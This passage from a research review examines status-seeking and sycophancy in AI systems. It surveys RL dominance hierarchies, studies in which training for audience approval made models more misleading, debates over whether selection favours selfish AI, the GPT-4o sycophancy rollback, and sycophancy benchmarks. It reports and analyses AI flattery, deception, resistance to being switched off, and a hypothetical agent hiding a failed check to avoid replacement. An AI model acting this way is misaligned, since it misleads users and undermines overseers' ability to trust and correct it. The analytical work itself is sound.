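| Repeated dealings, partner free to leave | 2 × 5 = 10 | 10 × 3 − 4 = 26 |
| Ten dealings, partner unable to leave | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 3 − 4 = 26 |

Threats work better than skill when the parties meet only once or when the partner can't leave. But partners who can't leave may resist, as followers did in the studies by Ronay and colleagues when they united against dominant leaders. If resistance reduced the threatening agent's gain by 3 points each time, the agent would gain only 20 points over ten dealings, and skill would again be the better choice.

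The advantage of real skill also depends on whether the partner can check it, because otherwise a convincing show of skill works just as well. An unskilled agent that could fake skill convincingly for 1 point would collect 29 points over ten dealings, more than the skilled agent that spent 4 points to prove itself. So when partners can't check skill, agents have an instrumental reason to exaggerate it.

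People can switch from one chatbot to another in seconds, and they often can't tell whether a chatbot's answers are right. A chatbot that could benefit from status would therefore do better to look expert than to threaten anyone. Agents that a company has built into one workflow can't stop working with each other, so intimidation would be less risky for them. In both cases, though, a model has a reason to seek status only if the benefit serves its own goals. A chatbot's good reputation helps its developer sell subscriptions, but the model has a reason to protect that reputation only if it wants something that wider use would bring.

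### A pecking order among simple agents

Dominance can also appear among agents that have no concept of status. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to play Chicken, which has the same structure as the Hawk–Dove game. The two players simultaneously choose hawk or dove. The table gives a player's own score.

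| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Player plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Each population had six agents, each with its own network. In every round, the program paired the agents at random, and each agent saw only its opponent's number before it chose. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agents on the points in the table, with no reward for rank, being feared or beating anyone.

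The researchers counted one agent as dominating another if it played hawk against that opponent over 55 percentage points more often than the opponent played hawk against it. Their 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, and no hierarchy appeared in more than three populations. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The rest ranked the agents in a single order from top to bottom.

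Only 7% of the hierarchies contained a cycle, far fewer than chance would produce. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies, and only 720 of them rank the agents in a straight line, without cycles. If each pair had settled its relationship at random, about 98% of hierarchies would have contained a cycle. So what happened in one pair must have affected the others, probably because each agent used the same network against all five opponents. Learning to play hawk against one would then make it somewhat more likely to play hawk against the rest. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the winner effect.

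Luck seems to have determined which agent ranked highest. About 283 populations produced 231 different rankings, close to the 234 or so expected if each had drawn one of the 720 possible linear rankings at random.

The agents needed to recognise one another. Rachum and colleagues repeated the training but replaced the opponent's number with a random one in anywhere from none to all of the rounds. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more their rates of playing hawk differed. This makes sense because an agent that can't tell its opponents apart can't yield to one and stand firm against another.

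A hierarchy could also outlast most of its members. The researchers took a few trained agents from a settled population, grouped them with untrained ones, and trained the newcomers. In groups of two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the agents they had replaced, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents took no part in contests between newcomers, but they played hawk against newcomers in low positions and dove against those in high ones. The newcomers probably applied what they learned from this to contests with each other.

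The researchers found that the agents' hierarchies resembled those of hens and mice. In both the mice and the agents, for instance, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. The match with mice is less impressive because the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to maximize it.

### Why the subordinate yields

The payoffs explain why a pecking order is stable even though it treats its members unequally. Suppose first that there are no ranks and that each player expects the other to play hawk with probability p. A player's expected scores are

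hawk: −10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 15p

dove: −2p + 0(1 − p) = −2p.

If hawk scored higher, everyone would play hawk more often, p would rise, and hawk would become less attractive. Hawk and dove score equally when 5 − 15p = −2p, which gives p = 5/13, or about 0.38. Game theorists call this the mixed equilibrium. Each player then averages −10/13, or about −0.77 points a round, mainly because both play hawk in about 15% of meetings and lose 10 points each.

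When rank is settled, the dominant agent plays hawk and gets 5, while the subordinate plays dove and gets −2. They never fight, and their average score of 1.5 is higher than in the mixed equilibrium or when both play dove and get 0.

The subordinate's −2 is worse than the −0.77 it could expect without ranks, but it can't return to the mixed equilibrium on its own. Its opponent will play hawk, so it yields and loses 2 points rather than 10. The dominant agent has no reason to change either, since playing dove against a dove would cut its score from 5 to 0.

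Most members of a larger group also gain from having ranks. In a linear hierarchy of six agents, the average scores from top to bottom are 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. The fifth agent loses to four of the others but still does slightly better than in the mixed equilibrium, and only the bottom agent does worse than in that equilibrium.

A subordinate that could plan ahead might try to change places with its opponent. Each time it played hawk against an opponent that also played hawk, it would lose 8 points compared with yielding. If the opponent eventually yielded for good, the former subordinate would gain 7 points in every later meeting. It would lose 80 points in ten fights and recover them in 12 meetings. But the agents in the study by Rachum and colleagues could not have learned to accept a loss now for a higher rank later, because the algorithm scored each round separately.

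### Is this a motive or a convention?

Because of that scoring, these agents learned which choice scored best against each opponent, and a hierarchy formed without any of them seeking rank. The hierarchy is like the convention of driving on one side of the road, which everyone follows because everyone else does.

Some of the agents' behaviour looks a little more like a trait. If they did carry a habit of playing hawk from one opponent to the next, a general tendency to dominate can begin as a set of rewarded responses. Someone who watched only the finished agents might well describe the top one as domineering.

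Rachum and colleagues suggest two extensions that could help distinguish a motive from a convention. The first is to attach a penalty to high rank. If agents kept competing for the top place after the penalty outweighed the benefits, they would be treating rank as worth having in itself. The second is to use algorithms that let an agent account for how its opponents learn. Such an agent might work out how to make the others yield to it later, which would be seeking status as a means to other goals.

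The results may not carry over to language models. The simple agents had to discover the pecking order, but language models are trained on text about pecking orders and Chicken. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) describes a test of this problem with a different game, in which players score points by choosing the same option as their partner. Researchers described the game to 14 language models and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science and how it would end. The models identified the type of game and predicted that the players would converge. If language models formed a hierarchy while playing Chicken, they might likewise be reproducing an outcome described in their training text.

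Language models' behaviour also depends on the roles that researchers give them. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers had language models write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated populations that used them. Populations using one OpenAI model's strategies were at significant risk of becoming persistently aggressive, particularly when aggressive agents started in the majority. Aggression can therefore succeed and spread among strategies that language models write, but here it may only reflect the researchers' instructions. The same problem arises when researchers tell a model its rank.

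Players in Chicken also can't gain prestige, since none of them has any skill or help to offer. The experiment shows how simple rewards can produce dominance, but studying prestige requires a different kind of competition.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded language models for being preferred to a rival. Two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each audience member read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

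The simpler of the two training methods trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it. The second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn why a message had won. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles, and flagged false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the second method.

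| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

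The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, although they were instructed to stay truthful. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. A social media post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

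El and Zou call this a bargain in which models give up honesty for success, but success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama won more contests on social media while spreading less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales hardly changed. The paper's summary also makes the link look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by only 5.7%.

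The gains seem to be real. People who compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers.

This training resembles a contest for prestige, because an audience freely chooses whom to favour and can't easily check what it reads. But it doesn't show that the models wanted the audience's favour. Audiences may like specific details, and a model that learns to supply more of them will sometimes invent one. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from extra training of any kind.

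*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) later found a similar effect in bargaining where one party knows something the other doesn't. The researchers trained another Qwen model to get as much as it could from each deal. They did not reward deception, and they penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model became a stronger but less honest negotiator, whether buying or selling. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the deals became one-sided and the two parties ended up with less in total.

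### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Competition also leads companies to copy successful AI systems and drop the others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this process will favour selfish systems. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems have no genes, but they already meet all three conditions.

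Hendrycks names several traits that could help an AI spread. One is being useful, and another is only appearing useful, for example by telling people what they already believe. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easier to switch off. An AI that gains influence will achieve more for its owner, who will then keep using it. An AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so a company that uses it may beat its competitors.

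Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. By that definition, a chatbot that gained users by exaggerating its abilities would be selfish even if it wanted nothing. Selection could therefore fill the market with systems that behave as if they sought status before any of them had a motive to do so.

The argument depends on what selection rewards. A simple form of the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, makes this clear. If copies are faithful, the change in the average level of a trait is

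Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the amount of the trait in each individual, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The trait spreads if individuals with more of it leave more copies.

Suppose that 10% of the agents on the market exaggerate their results. If buyers are impressed and make 1.2 copies of each exaggerating agent for every copy of an honest one, exaggerators will make up 41% of the market after ten rounds of copying. If buyers check the results and make only 0.8 copies, their share will fall to about 1%. Both markets meet the three conditions for natural selection.

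Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, base their reply on this difference. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions but argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which creatures reproduce without anyone choosing among them. When people control reproduction, they get the traits they select for. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, because dogs that attack people are rarely bred. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since developers decide which models to copy, change or abandon, and they try to remove signs of deceit or a desire for dominance.

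Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication does not guarantee safety, because people also breed dogs to be vicious and could do the same with military AI. They also think market competition does not have to favour dangerous products. For example, flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and crashes ruined reputations.

Their reply works better against dominance than against the pursuit of prestige. People can select against threats because they notice when an assistant threatens them, but they are much less likely to notice an exaggerated report. The models in the study by El and Zou were fully domesticated, since researchers chose the goal and controlled every copy. Yet most of them became more misleading because the audience rewarded how a message looked. Boudry himself says in a later essay that demand for helpful and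 obedient AI has made some systems annoyingly sycophantic.

### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, renewed the argument in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. They think AI capable of evolving in the full Darwinian sense may soon emerge.

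They also doubt that the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. Breeding has made animals easier to control, but selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. Any imperfect attempt to stop AI from reproducing will also favour the systems that get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This doesn't require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects.

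Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability does not bring a desire to dominate, and notes that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program's score doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, so its training could never reward it for misleading people. Models that sell, campaign or bargain succeed partly by influencing what people believe, so their training could reward them for it.

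The two sides also disagree about how to describe many people copying and adapting AI systems. Müller and colleagues think this looks like an ecosystem, because some platforms will select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares it to thousands of farmers and dog owners breeding animals in different directions. In his view, an AI that people select for holding attention may do harm, but the harm comes from human aims such as profit. Where the harm comes from matters for deciding who is responsible, but less for predicting behaviour, because a system bred to win attention will try to win it regardless of who is responsible.

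A shortened version of Boudry's essay appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find in testing. They add that deception gives an AI leverage over people however the deception arose, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. Because the stakes are so high, they want regulation before the danger is certain. Rana and Singh (2026) also responded that month, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They pointed out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody defines it in measurable terms.

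Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits, and that current models do not deceive anyone for their own benefit. In biology, successful deception makes the deceiver's genes more common, but once a language model is in use, nothing about its future depends on whether it fools a user. He thinks such models have only narrow goals that people have given them and would sit idle forever without a request.

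This is a strong objection to the idea that today's models have evolved a selfish drive, but it is less convincing as an account of what training can do. Training made the bargaining models less honest because dishonest replies scored better, even though nothing was at stake for the models themselves. A reader of Boudry's essay also objected that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that these periods are getting longer.

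The instrumental argument also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies in the earlier paper. They consider an AI that understands how people select among systems and hides its selfishness to survive. They call this close to circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have anything to hide. But instrumental convergence, which they set aside as a separate question, gives an AI another reason to hide things. The agent that has to finish its repair by Friday might conceal a failed check because the engineers would otherwise replace it before the work was done.

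## Sycophancy and training for approval

Over several years, competition between products could favour chatbots that flatter users. Post-training can favour flattery within weeks, because its rewards depend partly on how much people like a reply. One result is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with, flatters or validates users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

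Sycophancy is fairly easy to measure, but it is hard to say what it has to do with status. People flatter to show deference, to win someone's good opinion, or out of habit, and the same compliment could come from any of these.

### How ratings become a reward

Suppose a user opening a café asks a chatbot to comment on a budget that leaves out rent. The user expects to break even within three months. A developer collects two replies and asks a judge which is better. Reply A points out the missing rent and estimates that breaking even will take closer to eleven months. Reply B calls the plan thoughtful and agrees that three months is realistic for someone so well prepared.

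Reply A is much more useful, but the judge may not choose it. A judge who reads quickly can miss the rent too, and then A just looks gloomy. B is also more pleasant to read, especially for a judge told to imagine being the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, modelled such choices with the formula

p(B preferred to A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …),

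where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. Each φ stands for a feature of the replies, such as truthfulness. It is 1 if B has more of the feature, −1 if A has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that judges give to the feature.

Suppose agreeing with the user has an invented weight of 0.24 and truthfulness has an invented weight of 0.20. A judge who overlooks the rent sees no difference in truthfulness and prefers B with probability σ(0.24), or 56%. A judge who notices it still prefers B, but with probability σ(0.24 − 0.20), or 51%.

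The reward comes from a preference model, which developers train to predict these choices. In this example, B's reward would be about 0.04 higher than A's even if every judge noticed the rent.

Reinforcement learning can magnify such a small difference. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward r into

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

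Training makes replies with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If A and B are the only two replies, B gets +1 and A gets −1 whether the gap between their scores is 0.04 or 4. In real training, replies also differ in length, detail and accuracy, so agreement accounts for only part of each adjustment. But the effect of a slight preference for agreement can add up over thousands of prompts.

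### Early evidence

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When asked to comment on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

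To test whether human judgements could be responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features and fitted the formula above to the judges' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the judges chose. However, no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and judges also favoured truthful replies.

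A preference model seems much more likely to favor a correction over a sycophantic reply if the correction explains why the user is wrong. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that persuasively endorsed them with replies that corrected them. Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but the model still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People who compared these replies without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

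Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining or the examples of good replies it was trained on must have contributed. Rates of sycophancy in assistants several generations old are weak evidence about current models, but the mechanism remains relevant because developers still train models on preferences.

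### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product started on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

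The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A few of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. But the standard evaluations looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new model. OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers.

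This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, because the people who liked the replies also supplied the measure of success. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Flattery in personal advice

Users who ask for advice about a quarrel rarely state facts that a researcher can check. In *ELEPHANT*, Myra Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. (Myra Cheng is a computer scientist at Stanford, not the psychologist who studied influence in student groups.) The study compared answers from 11 models with people's answers to the same requests for advice.

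| Behaviour on general advice questions | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

These figures could partly reflect politeness. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, argues that this scoring counts warmth as sycophancy. In its experiment, a newer model wrote cold replies designed to minimise all three scores. The replies were rated free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user an appropriate amount of validation.

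Another *ELEPHANT* test avoids this problem. The researchers took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had decided that the writer was not at fault in a conflict. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the wrongdoer's point of view. The models then judged whether each narrator was in the wrong, and they cleared both narrators in 48% of cases. Warmth can't explain this result, because the models gave only a verdict. But the wrongdoer's version may have been more sympathetic than the original, and a human who read only that version might have cleared the narrator too.

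In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues also tested the effects of sycophancy on users. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, they report that models did so 48% more than humans, who did so 39% of the time. The 48% must mean percentage points, because The Decoder gives a range of 38 to 55 points above the human rate for individual models. The average model therefore endorsed the user about 87% of the time. Models also sided with the user in 51% of r/AmITheAsshole posts where readers had blamed the writer, and endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

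In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts with 1,605 people in total, found larger effects. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human made a significant difference. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* suggests that sycophancy had these effects partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often.

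People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies higher and were more inclined to use it again. So flattery raised the chatbot's standing with its users, whatever caused the flattery.

### How much do raters prefer agreement?

Many of the user claims in a preference dataset are true, and a judge who prefers agreement with a true claim isn't rewarding sycophancy. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) took this into account. It graded replies in three human preference datasets on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

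| Source of the preferences | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers imagining they are the user (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Real users comparing chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The differences shrink further, to between 0.1 and 2.3 percentage points, when only inappropriate agreement counts. In Chatbot Arena, users disliked having a valid claim wrongly challenged more than they liked agreement with a bad one. The effect also depends on who is judging. When a user made an invalid moral claim, judges in Chatbot Arena favoured agreeable replies by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment disfavoured them by 2.3 points.

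These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery. Training could still amplify a small preference, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these preferences.

The researchers trained models with AI judges, which developers often use in place of people. They looked for values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and chose 20. Claude Opus wrote instructions for judging replies by each value. Its prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

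The researchers then used GRPO to train some copies of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that favoured one of the values, and others with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the second 36.93%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily from 0.34 points after ten steps to 2.95 points at the end. Because only the judge's instructions differed within each pair, this is the best causal evidence that the choice of reward affects sycophancy. However, the effect was small, and values picked at random raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. A judge with neutral instructions still produced a rate of 37.89%, so most of the sycophancy had another source.

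### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sent 3,298 messages to 14 models released between 2024 and early 2026. Each message contained a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify, and put some pressure on the model to agree. In one, a student applying to college has built an essay around an unsupported statistic and must submit it in three days. Claude 4.6 Opus agreed inappropriately with 0.2% of the messages and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 48%. Training on human text and preferences therefore does not inevitably produce sycophancy at the higher rate.

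Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The models seem to use information about the user to tailor their answers to that user, although a long conversation with a different person also raised the rate by about two points.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic says the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but the summary gives no rate. Sonnet 4.6 had already agreed inappropriately with well under 1% of the messages in the Meta study, so Anthropic's tests must detect something that those messages did not reveal. Anthropic also expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, and training against flattery may well make a model too discouraging.

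### Answers to personality questionnaires

People also seek approval by describing themselves favourably. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, tested whether models do this when they can tell they are taking a personality test. The researchers varied how many questions a model saw at once, since a test is harder to recognise from one question than from many.

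When the models could see more questions, their answers shifted towards traits that people admire, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, which are very large effects. Rewording the questions or changing their order made little difference. Reversing the questions, so that agreement indicated the less desirable trait, reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it, so a general tendency to agree explains only part of the shift.

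The models may have been trying to make a good impression. They could also have learned the pattern from people, who answer questionnaires in the same flattering way, and reproduced it without caring what the researcher thinks. In either case, a model that scores low on a questionnaire about the desire for dominance may just have recognised what the questions were testing.

### Three explanations of flattery

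In Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige, learners flatter the people they learn from, so a sycophantic model would be acting as a follower rather than claiming rank. If models have picked up this pattern, they should flatter knowledgeable users more than others.

In Byrnes's theory, flattery and prestige seeking both come from approval reward, which is stronger when an encounter feels important. If models copied this pattern from humans, they should flatter most when the user cares a lot about the answer and would be upset by disagreement, and models that flatter a lot should also tend to boast.

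The third explanation is that sycophancy is a habit reinforced by ratings, with no aim behind it. If so, it should appear wherever raters liked it, even when the user is not an expert and has little at stake, and disappear where raters disliked it.

#### Does sycophancy rise with the user's expertise?

In the most direct test, a user's claimed expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, such as a professor of computer science, the rate changed by at most 4.4% in any model. In the two models the researchers examined internally, the representations of users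 with different expertise largely overlapped.

Other experiments found a large effect when the expert was someone other than the user. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a line after each medical question attributed a wrong answer to someone of a particular rank. Among questions that the models could answer correctly without this hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma when the hint came from a qualified physician. The same hint from a first-year student had very little effect.

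One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also among the seven unaffected by the user's expertise. The order of the text may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues put the user's opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put the hint after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim to the end of the prompt made all five models tested more likely to accept it. Several authorities also swayed models more than a single authority did, including a model without post-training. People similarly copy those whom others already copy.

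Deferring to an expert is not necessarily sycophantic, because an expert's opinion is evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) defines sycophancy about facts as support that follows the user's apparent view more than any new evidence from the user justifies. By that definition, a model that trusts a physician more than a student on a medical question may only be weighing evidence, though it weighs that evidence badly if it abandons a correct answer.

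Models also change their answers more often when they are uncertain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same question many times to see how consistently they answered, then offered a wrong alternative. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to it 5.5% of the time when its answers had been unanimous and 21.9% when they had varied. Attributing the alternative to a panel of senior economists generally made the models more likely to switch. The researchers treat switching from a unanimous answer as pure sycophancy. But in their main experiment, the user only asked the model to consider another option and expressed no opinion for it to agree with. A model might well take the request as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

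Overall, models defer to experts as sources of information, but there is little sign that they ingratiate themselves with expert users. A better test would use expertise that is irrelevant to the question. If a model treats prestigious users the way people do, it should praise a famous surgeon's poetry more than a student's. Because the surgeon's fame is no evidence of the poem's quality, the extra praise could not be explained as deference to relevant expertise.

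#### Does it rise with the user's emotional stake?

Several results fit this prediction. Assistants praised a text more when the user had written it. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe", which suggests that it matters whether the opinion belongs to the person reading the reply. Steering Claude towards warm emotions also made it more sycophantic.

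The strongest evidence comes from the Meta study, which varied the user's apparent openness to disagreement from low (hostile to it) to high (welcoming feedback). The table shows how often some of the models agreed inappropriately.

| Model | Low openness | Medium openness | High openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 62.8% | 32.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
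| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Average of all 14 models | 34.2% | 16.6% | 14.0% |

Models gave way more than twice as often to users who would dislike disagreement as to those who would welcome it. A person who feared disapproval would do the same. But the stakes made almost no difference, with average rates of 22.3% at medium stakes and 20.9% at high stakes. The researchers defined stakes by the harm that agreement could do rather than by how much the user cares, so the similar rates are only weak evidence against Byrnes's explanation.

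#### Does it follow what raters liked?

Raters also favoured agreement more when the user was less open to disagreement. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreeable replies was 21.8 points for users with low openness and 13.4 points for users with high openness. The other two datasets show the same pattern. The table above is therefore equally consistent with a habit learned from ratings and a desire for approval.

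The results for stakes fit the habit explanation slightly better. Higher stakes strengthened raters' preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but weakened it in HH-RLHF, from 12.5 to 2.9. A model trained on a mixture of such data would have no consistent pattern to learn, and the 14 models showed none. The experiment with AI judges also supports the habit explanation, since sycophancy rose or fell depending on the instructions for giving rewards.

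Human ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy. Two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, OPT and Pythia, had no training on human preferences, and every model tested agreed with the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time. A weak model may do this because it tends to repeat a letter it has recently read. But human text also contains a lot of polite agreement, and Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

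Of the three explanations, the evidence best supports the one that treats sycophancy as a habit that began with imitation and grew with reward. It doesn't rule out something like a desire for approval, because raters are people and mostly reward what a person seeking approval would write. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where the user is emotionally invested but raters dislike flattery. Community Alignment contains some cases where users made unsupported claims about themselves, and its annotators preferred the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points. Researchers could train one copy of a model on those judgements and another on Chatbot Arena. The first copy should stop flattering people about themselves if sycophancy is only a habit, but should still flatter users who are plainly hoping for praise if training has produced a more general desire for approval.

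### Is sycophancy a disposition to seek status?

Sycophancy appears even when a model has not been assigned a role. The prompts in the *ELEPHANT* dataset were requests for ordinary advice and contained no rivals, ranks or promotions. Sycophancy also recurs across tasks as different as marking maths solutions and judging family quarrels. Many models therefore have a disposition to agree with users, though it was nearly absent in the latest Claude models in the Meta study.

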